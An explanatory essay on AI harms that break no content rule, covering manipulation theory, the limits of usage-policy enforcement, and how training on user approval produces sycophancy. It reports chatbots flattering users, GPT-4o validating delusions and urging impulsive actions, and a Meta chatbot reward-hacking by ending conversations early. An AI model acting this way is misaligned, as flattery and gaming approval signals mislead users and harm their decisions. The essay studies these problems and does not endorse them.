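# Harms from AI products that break no content rule: manipulation, loss of public trust, and governance responses

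## What harms can an AI product cause without breaking any content rule?

Generative AI products make text, images, audio or video on request. The best known are chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Their providers publish usage policies that list what customers may not do with the product, and social media platforms and online shops set terms for what people post there. A content rule is any rule in these policies or terms that permits or forbids a particular prompt, output or use. Typical rules forbid fraud, sexual images of children and help with weapons. Providers enforce their content rules through model refusals, automated filters, human review and account bans.

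An AI product can cause harm even when every prompt and output follows the content rules. For example, a chatbot can flatter a user into a bad decision, or persuade a voter by presenting only true facts that favor one side.

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), an early description of the problem from inside the industry, examines how people abuse generative AI tools. The researchers worked at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; Jigsaw, a Google unit that studies online threats; and Google.org, the company's charitable arm. They gathered media reports from January 2023 to March 2024, using manual keyword searches and software that scans social media, blogs and news sites. After removing duplicates and irrelevant items, they had 191 cases. Two researchers independently coded the tactics in each report. Where the reporting allowed, the team also recorded who was responsible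 and what they wanted.

In nearly nine out of ten cases, people used the products' ordinary capabilities, such as imitating a voice or writing a lot of text quickly. The remaining cases were attacks on the models themselves, almost all of them demonstrations by researchers. The team found only two such attacks outside research. The most common goal was to shape opinion (27%), followed by profit (21%) and fraud (18%). These percentages are shares of 249 tactic counts rather than of the 191 cases, because one case could involve several tactics.

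Among the ordinary uses, the researchers noticed a newer group that were "neither overtly malicious" nor in explicit breach of the tools' terms. For example, consultants to a Philadelphia sheriff filled her campaign website with favourable news stories that an AI tool had made up. Two activist groups recreated the voices of people who died in school shootings to press Congress for action on gun violence. The researchers thought the potential for harm was still significant, because undisclosed material of this sort makes it hard to tell a genuine portrayal from a manufactured one.

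Marchal and colleagues do not report how large this group is. Their figures for opinion and profit do not show its size either, because they mix permitted uses with plainly forbidden ones. For example, 11 of the 51 tactic counts under profit were sexual images of people who had not consented, which providers generally ban whatever the customer's purpose. 404 Media's news report on the study, *Google: AI Potentially Breaking Reality Is a Feature Not a Bug*, applied the description to the "vast majority" of the harms, but Marchal and colleagues had applied it only to certain uses, such as mass-produced content and personalised political messages.

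404 Media had better reason to suspect an undercount. The researchers acknowledged that journalists prefer sensational incidents, and quiet harms that break no rule are among the least sensational. *Mapping the misuse of generative AI*, a summary of the work by Marchal and Xu (2024), adds that the researchers made no comparison with older methods such as image editing, which anecdotal evidence suggested were still more common.

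Marchal and colleagues counted only deliberate use by a person or organisation as misuse, and also excluded harm that arises from a system's own limitations "without a discernible actor". If a chatbot flatters everyone who talks to it, no one is misusing it, so it could not have appeared among the 191 cases, however much damage it did.

### Three sources of harm

Sometimes the harm comes from a customer who uses the product as the rules allow. Some politicians in the Google study used AI reproductions of their own voices to address constituents in the constituents' native languages. The politicians were entitled to use their own voices, and nothing suggests that the messages were false. But without disclosure, a listener would assume that the politician speaks Spanish or Mandarin, and might like them more for it.

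In other cases, a product's behaviour harms its own user without anyone misusing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science with an advisory panel from over 30 countries, covers these harms under unintended effects. It cites multiple studies of products that developers had optimised for engagement, meaning to keep people using them. Some were companion chatbots, which people use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support. Such products can foster psychological dependence and reinforce harmful beliefs, even when each of the thousands of messages they send is unobjectionable.

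*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) assembles 9,001 AI incidents from public databases. One of its two opening examples is from November 2024, when Google's Gemini told a student to die. A provider can write a rule against saying that, but it is much harder to write one against an AI companion that always acts a little too glad to see its user.

Parties other than the developer can also influence a product's behaviour. AI agents, for example, are systems that act on a user's behalf as well as answering questions. The 2026 paper *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* lists advertisers, platform operators and tool providers among the parties who can shape an agent's conduct without attacking the system, through contracts, default settings and commercial incentives.

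The last source of harm is the accumulation of items that each do little harm, such as a dull AI-written travel guide. Marchal and colleagues describe content farms, whose operators mass-produce low-quality articles, books and product advertisements to save costs and collect advertising revenue. They argue that a very large number of such items could give people more to check than they can manage and make them sceptical of digital information altogether. Public figures can then exploit this doubt by dismissing genuine evidence as fake, an advantage that researchers call the liar's dividend.

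Cumulative harm of this kind can easily go unreported. Allmendinger and colleagues compared incidents with the risk statements that companies must file with the US securities regulator. The filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, but in only 2% of what the researchers call social system harms, which include damage to the information ecosystem, democratic processes and the distribution of power. They argue that because such harms fall on everyone, no single victim can hold the company to account, and the harm never becomes a financial risk worth disclosing to investors. Because these figures measure what companies report, they are weak evidence of how much damage each category does.

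### Persuasion and its neighbours

Two of the three sources of harm involve attempts to influence somebody. Researchers mostly agree on what to call the different types of influence, though they dispute where one type ends and another begins. Much of the vocabulary in AI research comes from a framework in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024). *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) later refined that framework for experiments.

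Persuasion is any attempt to change a person's beliefs or actions by communication. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and leaves the person free to test them. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a mental shortcut or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, the deliberate planting of a false belief, is one kind of manipulation, but much manipulation involves no lie. For example, someone can play on a friend's real loneliness to get a favour without saying anything untrue.

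Coercion and nudging are separate from all of these. Coercion restricts someone's options, typically by a threat, until only one reasonable choice is left. Nudging leaves the options as they are and alters the setting in which the person chooses, for example by changing which option comes first or which is the default.

### Process harm and outcome harm

Suppose that a user asks a chatbot where to put some savings, and the chatbot recommends a particular fund.

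An AI product might persuade a user to buy an investment honestly, by setting out the fees, past returns and risks for the user to weigh. Nobody has interfered with the user's reasoning, but the purchase can still turn out badly because even good reasons can leave out important information. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of someone who is persuaded by sound arguments to cook a child a nutritious meal and has no way of knowing that the child is allergic to an ingredient.

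Suppose instead that the chatbot falsely says the fund closes to new investors at midnight, and the user panics and buys. The user has suffered a process harm, which is the wrong that a manipulative attempt does to a person's reasoning. If the fund then loses money, the user also suffers an outcome harm, which is the damage that follows when an attempt changes a person's belief or action to their detriment. If the fund does well, the process harm is the only harm.

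Finally, suppose the user looks up the fund, finds no deadline and keeps the money. The user loses nothing, but under Akbulut and colleagues' scheme the attempt is still a process harm, because the chatbot tried to bypass the user's judgement.

Manipulation by an AI product can be considered a harm even when it leaves nobody worse off. Many ethicists regard manipulation as a *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an act, although other considerations can outweigh it. Akbulut and colleagues add a practical reason, that a developer can observe how a model behaves before release but not what its future users will lose. They also point out that a low level of harm to each individual may add up to a large harm across a society, which a test that counts only serious personal losses would miss. Lawmakers have tended to look at outcomes instead. The EU's AI Act, for example, prohibits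 manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

In experiments with 10,101 people, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model behaved manipulatively did not consistently predict whether it changed people's minds. Counting manipulative messages is therefore a poor way to estimate the damage, and a lack of visible damage doesn't prove that a model behaves well.

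### Where legitimate influence ends

All of this assumes that we can tell manipulation from fair persuasion. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers disagree about how to draw the distinction. El-Sayed and colleagues, who rely on it, concede that it is "hard to sustain in practice" because the two often occur together. They give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and shames the client's body in the same session.

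*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) offers an influential definition of manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally exploits a weakness in someone's decision-making, and the target doesn't notice and couldn't easily do so. On this view, persuasion and coercion are both open, and the distinguishing sign of manipulation is that people feel played when they find out about it afterwards.

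Much manipulation happens openly, which is an obvious objection to the theory that manipulation is hidden influence. The philosopher Robert Noggle presses this objection in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), his survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A parent whose teenager nags for a new phone knows exactly what is going on, and so do the targets of most guilt trips. Susser and colleagues had anticipated the objection and replied that such cases are usually failed attempts at concealment. That reply seems strained for nagging, which nobody tries to conceal. Flattery by a chatbot poses a different problem for the theory, because the user can see the compliment but not the reason for it.

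Some philosophers define manipulation as trickery, which means inducing a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or some other faulty state of mind. This definition covers undeserved praise, but peer pressure and emotional blackmail need not involve a trick. Others define manipulation as pressure that stops short of coercion, which covers a companion chatbot that acts hurt when its user logs off, but not the chatbot that invents a midnight deadline. Widening the definition to all non-rational influence would make it too broad, since it would then include graphic pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets and even dressing up for a job interview.

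Noggle's own solution, from 2025, is that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake. Trickery leads people into a faulty state of mind, while pressure leads them to act against their better judgement. Noggle acknowledges doubt about whether pressure works this way. Shlomo Cohen, another philosopher, argues that no definition will succeed because manipulation blends gradually into ordinary influence. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein shares some of this scepticism but thinks it matters less than it appears to, because a law needs only an approximate definition that identifies the forms worth regulating.

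People disagree about nudges in the same way. Susser and colleagues consider a nutrition label innocent because it helps people think, but they consider a cafeteria that puts salad at eye level to be plausibly manipulating its customers, perhaps with good justification. Defenders of nudging answer that something has to be at eye level. Similarly, a chatbot has to mention some fact first and leave others out. Noggle replies that passengers in a crowded subway car can't avoid bumping into one another, but this doesn't entitle a man to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes. Likewise, the fact that some influence is inevitable doesn't entitle anyone to choose it for their own ends. Noggle also notes that even accurate information might manipulate through what the speaker selects. A chatbot that argues a political case from true facts raises this concern even though it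 looks like rational persuasion by the usual definitions, because the listener is reasoning from evidence that somebody else picked.

Susser and colleagues, like many other philosophers, hold that manipulation requires intent, and it is far from clear that a chatbot has any. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) identifies a pressing question for designers, which is how to evaluate influence that no identifiable human intention explains. Michael Klenk's test is whether the influencer cares if the method reveals good reasons to the target. This is more useful than denying that software manipulates, or saying that it does so only in a looser sense. A system built to raise engagement by whatever works would fail the test. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid the question of intent by defining manipulative outputs through their likely effect on a person's decision-making. That is probably the sensible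 course for judging products, since researchers can measure the effect.

Scholars also disagree about what a manipulated person loses. Susser and colleagues argue that the deepest harm is the loss of autonomy, the capacity to decide for oneself how to live. Klenk and Jeff Hancock replied in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so anyone who claims a loss of autonomy has to show it by experiment. Cohen goes further and denies that manipulation is typically bad, because so much everyday tact is manipulative.

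Bengio and colleagues warn that measures against manipulation will probably also curtail beneficial uses of AI in education, emotional support and commerce. The vaguer the boundary of manipulation, the more of these uses a cautious developer will give up. The wording of a message does not always show whether it is manipulative. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* describes a hypothetical AI agent that prompts its user to stand up. The prompt is helpful if the user's vital signs suggest a health risk, but it may be exploitative manipulation if the agent issues it mainly to satisfy an insurer's compliance requirement.

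## Why do content rules and their enforcement miss these harms?

Providers enforce content rules mainly by checking what users type and how the product responds. This works well for a request for bomb-making instructions, which is dangerous whoever sends it. It works much less well when the words are harmless and the danger comes from the sender's purpose or from thousands of similar messages.

### How enforcement works

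Enforcement starts with the usage policy. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) collected the policies of 30 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and image generators. Developers make these policies legally binding by including them in their terms of service or the model's licence.

Klyman read 30 policies line by line and counted 127 distinct prohibited uses. Anthropic's policy listed 69 and OpenAI's 46, while two developers listed fewer than ten. Misinformation and disinformation were among the most common, explicitly banned in 26 policies, compared with 21 for material that harms children. Klyman suggests that some developers respond more to political and reputational risk than to assessments of harm. The count may not support that conclusion, since all 30 policies also forbid illegal content in general, which covers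 child abuse images without naming them. His data are from April 2024, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have since revised their policies.

Developers then try to build the policy into the model by removing some forbidden material from the training data and training the model to refuse certain requests. For GPT-4, OpenAI reduced the amount of erotic text in the training data and trained the model to refuse direct requests for illicit advice. Refusal training covers the kinds of request that a developer has decided to forbid, which don't usually include ordinary persuasion. In experiments, models have complied fully when researchers told them to persuade people.

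Once the product is in use, filters check prompts and outputs. A filter is often a separate model trained on labelled examples of harmful content. If it flags a prompt, the user gets a warning or error message instead of an answer. If it flags an output, the product may remove or blur it.

*I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviews the policies of 14 online tools that generate text or images, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Midjourney. Companies disclosed automated filters for seven of the tools and human review for five, mostly with little technical detail. Other companies may use the same methods without mentioning them.

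The last step in enforcement is action against the account. According to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page, Google notifies users of confirmed violations and may restrict repeat offenders' use of its AI products or their whole Google account. Users can appeal a restriction. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the company may warn users or slow, limit, suspend or terminate their access.

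According to Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans. These figures cover breaches of any of Anthropic's terms, including its rules on the countries in which people may use Claude, so they do not measure how many users broke a content rule.

### What enforcement catches

In October 2026 OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts behind two covert influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The Russian operators ran a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center, and recruited people in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to forge supposedly leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings, mainly to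 damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. Some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles to online publications under the invented names. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles with these bylines in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles, prepare the pitches and write batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention.

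OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid deceit and impersonation, so both campaigns broke the rules. Yet many of the individual requests were ordinary. A real freelance journalist might also ask ChatGPT to tidy up an article and draft a pitch. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, reports that the Russian operatives also used ChatGPT to update their bosses, and that these updates provided information about campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia. A filter would not normally block a progress report, which becomes evidence only when somebody reads it alongside the rest of the account's activity.

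Two other cases from 2026 also depended on who was behind the accounts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, that the company banned in June. One group produced comments and images claiming that AI data centres were raising families' electricity prices. OpenAI called this a legitimate debate, and an ordinary American could have posted the same comments, but the company objected to the covert campaign behind them.

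OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. Investigators checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet, some under the wrong author's name. ChatGPT had not written the articles, so checking its outputs alone would not have revealed the scheme.

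Providers can therefore look well beyond a single message when they have a hostile actor to investigate. Their investigators look for people who hide their identity and aims. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) likewise covers "threat actors" and their malicious operations in areas such as fraud, surveillance and influence campaigns. But a companion chatbot that makes a lonely user dependent on it has no threat actor behind it. Even for covert campaigns, these reports cover only those the companies found, so they don't show how many went unnoticed.

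### Why other harms get through

A filter that judges each prompt or reply separately will miss harm that builds up over time. Suppose a user is thinking of leaving a secure job to sell an invention. A chatbot calls the idea bold, then praises the business plan, then admires the user's courage. After three weeks of this, the user resigns. None of the replies is worse than what a kind friend might write. A stricter filter would not help much, because it would have to block the first compliment.

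Mass-produced articles raise the same problem, because a filter that looks for harmful articles will pass each one that is harmless on its own. A provider could instead monitor whole conversations or a customer's total output, but it would have to decide how much praise or how many articles to allow. It would also have to watch its users more closely, and Klyman warns that such monitoring can breach users' privacy if the developer protects the data badly.

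Many harms depend on what happens after the output leaves the product. The same invented news story can serve as a film prop or deceive voters, depending on where it appears and whether it is labeled. Gao and colleagues found that 12 of the 14 tools had rules about how users may distribute or reuse outputs, and eight forbade users to pass outputs off as human work. They note that providers have limited practical power to enforce these rules. OpenAI did trace the Burke Institute's posts across several social networks, but only by investigating one suspicious group of accounts.

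Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer, may not see users' prompts. Twelve of the 30 developers in Klyman's study released their main models this way.

Usage policies restrict what customers do, so they are poorly suited to harm done by the product itself. Klyman distinguishes these policies from behaviour specifications, which set out how the model should act. OpenAI forbids customers to use its services to "manipulate or deceive people". If ChatGPT flatters a user into a bad investment, the user has not manipulated anyone, and closing the account would punish the person who was harmed.

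Anthropic's usage policy comes closer. It bans deploying products that use "subliminal, manipulative, or deceptive techniques" to impair people's decisions, which would apply to a business that built a clingy companion chatbot on Claude. But the policy covers only the people and businesses that submit inputs to Anthropic's products, so it does not govern how Claude treats users of Anthropic's own app. Testing can have the same gap. OpenAI has admitted that its launch-blocking tests focused on malicious users.

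Usage policies also move responsibility from the company to the user. In 12 of the 14 tools that Gao and colleagues studied, the policies made users ultimately liable for their inputs, outputs and later use of the outputs. Klyman argues that users are often badly placed to carry this responsibility. It may be fair to blame someone who sets out to spread self-harm material online, but not a vulnerable person who turns to a model for help.

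User reports could fill only some of these gaps. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes them as one of two pillars of enforcement, alongside the company's own detection systems. But someone who enjoys a chatbot's flattery has no reason to report it and might well press the thumbs-up button. Outsiders who come across a misleading article can't easily complain to the provider either, because they don't know which product wrote it. Apart from copyright complaints, only five of the 14 tools came with an explanation of how users could act against problematic output.

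The complaints that do arrive may push providers to block less. Gao and colleagues also collected 1,123 Reddit posts, with 33,465 comments, about how six of the tools moderated creative work, and analysed a sample. Users gave many examples of the tools blocking malicious requests, but were also frustrated by unjustified blocks and the lack of help afterwards. The researchers had searched for words such as "censor", "ban" and "refuse", so they were bound to find more discussion of blocking than of harm that got through.

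Even a provider that could read everything would struggle to tell honest users from dishonest ones, because they often send the same request. A student preparing for a debate and the operator of fifty fake accounts might both ask for ten comments against a new bus lane. To avoid wronging the student, the provider would have to help the operator too. A better text filter can't separate them because the text is identical. The provider needs other evidence, such as a disguised location or a string of invented names, and a careful operator will try to hide that too.

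### Four cases under the current policies

Marchal and colleagues wrote that some troubling uses of AI did not explicitly break the tools' terms. Whether this is still true depends on the wording of the current policies. OpenAI's took effect on 20 November 2026. Anthropic's took effect on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has not changed since December of that year.

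The table applies the three policies to four uses. In the last use, a child has died in a school shooting, the parents have agreed to the use of the child's voice, and each call to Congress begins by disclosing that AI produced it.

| Use | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented positive news stories for a candidate | Forbids | Forbids if the aim is to deceive | Forbids |
| A politician's own cloned voice in other languages, undisclosed | Forbids for mass campaigning | Probably allows | Forbids in mass calls |
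| Travel guides produced in bulk | Forbids if they count as spam or deceit | Forbids if they count as spam or deceptively claim a human author | Forbids if they count as spam or use a fake author |
| A dead child's recreated voice, disclosed, in calls to Congress | Forbids as lobbying | Probably allows | Probably allows |

Anthropic's policy has the broadest wording against invented news stories. It forbids false or misleading information about candidates, whatever the user intended, and content that falsely appears to come from a news outlet. OpenAI's ban on deceit covers such stories, and its ban on political campaigning probably does too. *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a help page that explains the campaigning ban, lists fake endorsements and testimonials among the forbidden uses.

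Google forbids "deceptive actions" in general, but its clause on misleading claims about democratic processes requires an aim to deceive. That clause might not cover a consultant who asked for a summary of a candidate's press coverage and believed the stories the tool invented. The description by Marchal and colleagues therefore no longer fits the rules well for this use. The remaining difficulty is detection, since a request for a cheerful article about a sheriff's youth programme looks the same whether or not the programme exists.

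A politician can use AI to make recordings in their own voice in a language they don't speak. OpenAI forbids the use of someone's voice "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity", but here the speaker consents and isn't impersonating anyone. Its campaigning ban would apply if the politician sent recordings asking large numbers of people for their votes, but not if a mayor used them to announce a job fair. The general ban on deceiving people might apply to both, because listeners may wrongly believe that the politician speaks their language, but that would be a stretch when the message itself is genuine.

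Google's impersonation clause has the same gap. Google also forbids deceptive claims that a human alone created the content, but a user who plays a recording without saying how it was made has made no such claim. Only Anthropic addresses the missing disclosure directly, by forbidding large-scale automated calls or messages to voters "that conceal their artificial origin". A single video on the politician's website that isn't labelled as AI-generated would probably fall outside that clause.

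Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all forbid spam, but none of their policies defines it, and the term may not cover travel guides published in bulk. Google lists spam beside phishing and malware, which suggests that it refers to unwanted messages more than dull books. A publisher who invents a well-travelled author for the cover would break Anthropic's rule against fake personas and probably OpenAI's rule against deceit. Google's rule on human authorship would apply if the publisher claimed that this person wrote the whole book. If the guides name no author and their facts are roughly right, it is hard to find a clause that allows publishing one but forbids publishing five hundred.

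Companies' rules differ on whether parents could make lobbying calls with a labelled AI recreation of their dead child's voice. Google forbids impersonating a person "living or dead" without disclosure and with an aim to deceive, so it allows a labelled recording. Anthropic forbids impersonation that misleads an audience about where content comes from, and the label probably satisfies that rule too, even though the child never spoke the words. OpenAI requires a person's consent to use their voice but does not explain who can consent for someone who has died. That clause matters little here because OpenAI separately forbids lobbying, so it would forbid the calls whatever voice they used, along with a plain letter that ChatGPT wrote for the parents to send to Congress.

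### Would stricter rules work?

Since the policies already forbid deception, providers could try to close the remaining gaps with stricter wording. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), for example, took effect in June of that year with much broader restrictions on politics. It forbade users to promote any "political candidate, party, issue or position" or to lobby officials about legislation and policy.

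A rule like this catches a campaign that misleads people with true but selected facts, because the provider only has to recognise the subject, not find a lie. It would also have caught the recreated voices, however clearly they were labelled. But the same wording also covered a resident's request for help with a letter to the city council about a bus route. In August 2025 Anthropic narrowed the restrictions after users complained that they limited policy research, civic education and political writing. The current policy concentrates on concealment, such as hidden sponsors and networks of fake news outlets. A one-sided campaign that states only facts and runs under its own name can probably now use Claude.

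OpenAI kept its ban on campaigning but limited it to what its help page calls "scaled" messaging for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. A person may use ChatGPT to draft a speech or think of slogans, and OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) also permits translation and everyday writing. This rule can apply to truthful mass persuasion, which a ban on deception does not cover.

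The restrictions also prohibit a good deal of honest speech. They apply to everyone, not only to official campaigns, and they cover messages tailored to particular groups even if a person reviews each one before sending it. Parents who support a school-funding measure could not use ChatGPT to adapt their email for different neighbourhoods, and a candidate could not use it to build a public chatbot that answers voters' questions about her programme.

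Strict wording doesn't guarantee strict enforcement, either. An earlier version of OpenAI's policy banned personalised campaign materials, but when the Mozilla Foundation tested the ban with an ordinary ChatGPT subscription, its researchers produced personalised ads in about five minutes. That was one simple experiment with an older product, so it is poor evidence of how well the ban works today.

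Other changes to the wording would involve similar trade-offs. If Google removed "in order to deceive" from its clauses, it could more easily act against the careless consultant, but it would have to rely more on its exceptions for educational and artistic work, since a novelist's imitation newspaper can look exactly like a fake one. A rule requiring disclosure for all synthetic voices would cover the politician's recordings, but it would also apply to someone who has lost their voice to illness and speaks through a copy of it.

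Providers could address bulk content with a numerical limit. Klyman found that the developer AI21 Labs forbade customers to automatically post its model's output anywhere that more than 100 people might see it. Such a rule catches an automated content farm without anyone judging the quality of its articles. But it would also stop a town from automatically posting translated flood warnings, and it would not stop a publisher who uploads each travel guide by hand.

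Stricter enforcement can also hinder people who study these harms. Klyman cites research on seven major developers, none of which gave researchers a comprehensive exemption from its usage policy. OpenAI's current policy forbids "unsolicited safety testing", which could deter outsiders from checking whether ChatGPT manipulates its users.

A provider can sometimes change the output instead of refusing the request. Before the 2026 US midterm elections, OpenAI began answering requests for images of election interference with cartoons, which people are less likely to mistake for real photographs. Users can still make satire and illustrations, and OpenAI doesn't have to work out why they want the image. An equivalent is harder to see for a news story or a compliment, because neither has to look like a photograph to mislead people.

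Usage policies restrict what users do, so rewording one would not stop a chatbot from flattering them. OpenAI addresses this in its behaviour specification, the Model Spec, under which ChatGPT should avoid manipulating users or hiding relevant facts to steer them. Whether ChatGPT behaves that way depends on its training.

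## How does training on user approval teach a chatbot to flatter and manipulate?

A chatbot starts out as a model trained to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. To turn it into an assistant, developers first train it on examples of good replies. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt and a scoring system rates them. Each round of training adjusts the model to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely and those like the low-scoring ones less likely.

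In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores come from people's judgements. People can't rate every reply in a training run, so developers ask them to choose between pairs of replies and train a second model, the reward model, to give scores that predict their choices. The usual formula converts the gap between two replies' scores into the probability that people will prefer one to the other. That probability is 50% when the scores are equal and about 73% for a reply that scores one point higher.

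A score of this kind is a reward signal, and developers usually combine several. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of what the company considers, including whether replies are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The weight given to each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

### How the weights decide the winner

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a business plan with a serious flaw. A candid reply points out the flaw, while a flattering one praises the user's vision and mentions the flaw briefly at the end. The developer scores each reply for quality and for expected user approval, and adds the scores using a weight *w*:

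total reward = quality + *w* × approval

The scores in this table are invented.

| Reply | Quality | Approval | Total at *w* = 0.2 | Total at *w* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 1.14 |

The candid reply scores 0.2 higher than the flattering one on quality and 0.4 lower on approval. If quality has a weight of 1 and approval has a weight of *w*, the two replies' totals are equal at *w* = 0.5. Above 0.5, training favours the flattering reply, even though the developer hasn't asked for flattery and, as long as *w* is below 1, still gives quality more weight than approval.

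At *w* = 0.6 the flattering reply scores only 0.04 higher, but training can turn a small advantage into a large change in behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of training that multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(β × reward), then rescales the results to add up to one. β sets how hard training pushes towards high scores. If the model originally gave each reply half the time, it would flatter 60% of the time at β = 10 and 88% of the time at β = 50. If it originally flattered only 1% of the time, β = 50 would raise that to about 7%.

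Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate its user more than is warranted. Shapira and colleagues study one form of it, agreement with a user's false belief. They prove that light training increases this agreement if agreeing replies earn more reward on average than corrections. Under heavier training, the average may not predict the effect, because a few agreeing replies with exceptionally high scores can outweigh the rest. In their experiments, reward gaps between agreeing and correcting replies were common and changed the models' behaviour in every configuration.

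### Training on hearts

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta varied the weight that training gave to user approval in a real product, the Meta AI chatbot. Users of the chatbot can attach a heart to a reply. The researchers trained a reward model to predict which replies would get hearts, then trained three versions of the chatbot. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

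In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the lower weight increased hearts by 9.7% and the higher weight increased them by 28%. Helpfulness scores fell by 4% and 16%, respectively. Hearts increased most in role play, relationship support and casual companionship. Training on this feedback made the chatbot more cheerful for everyone, although users had originally left hearts on only about one reply in a thousand. At that rate, the 28% rise meant about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 replies.

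Users often left a heart as they ended a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The version with the highest weight began saying goodbye to people who hadn't finished talking. Meta didn't want a chatbot that cut conversations short; it had chosen hearts partly because users who left more of them were more likely to keep using the chatbot. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

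### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In the worked example, this corresponds to a higher *w*, although OpenAI's account does not give the weights.

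The update did well in offline tests, which use prepared prompts, and in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users and compare the results. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update because users had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. The A/B tests were a poor safeguard because they measured much the same approval that the training had rewarded, so a more flattering model would tend to score better on both.

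For the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Their sources said users preferred a version of ChatGPT known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly.

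After the release, ChatGPT told a user who mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. Fortune describes a more worrying exchange in which a user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, and the chatbot called this "incredibly powerful". OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Users could get these responses without malicious intent or a forbidden request.

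OpenAI responded on the night of Sunday 27 April by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of ChatGPT, which took about a day. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, GG, was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had himself complained about "the last couple of" updates. The company did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

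The episode fits the worked example well, but OpenAI changed several things at once, so it isn't a clean experiment like Meta's. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, as saying that the original system message also had unintended effects. User approval had also shaped GPT-4o before April. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) describes training on users' choices between pairs of replies, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Some staff had warned that relying too heavily on such signals could make the model unsafe.

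### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It later also scored replies for sycophancy while training GPT-5 and used the score as a reward signal, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). In offline tests, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying ones. OpenAI made these measurements itself, but they suggest that a reward signal can reduce flattery as well as encourage it.

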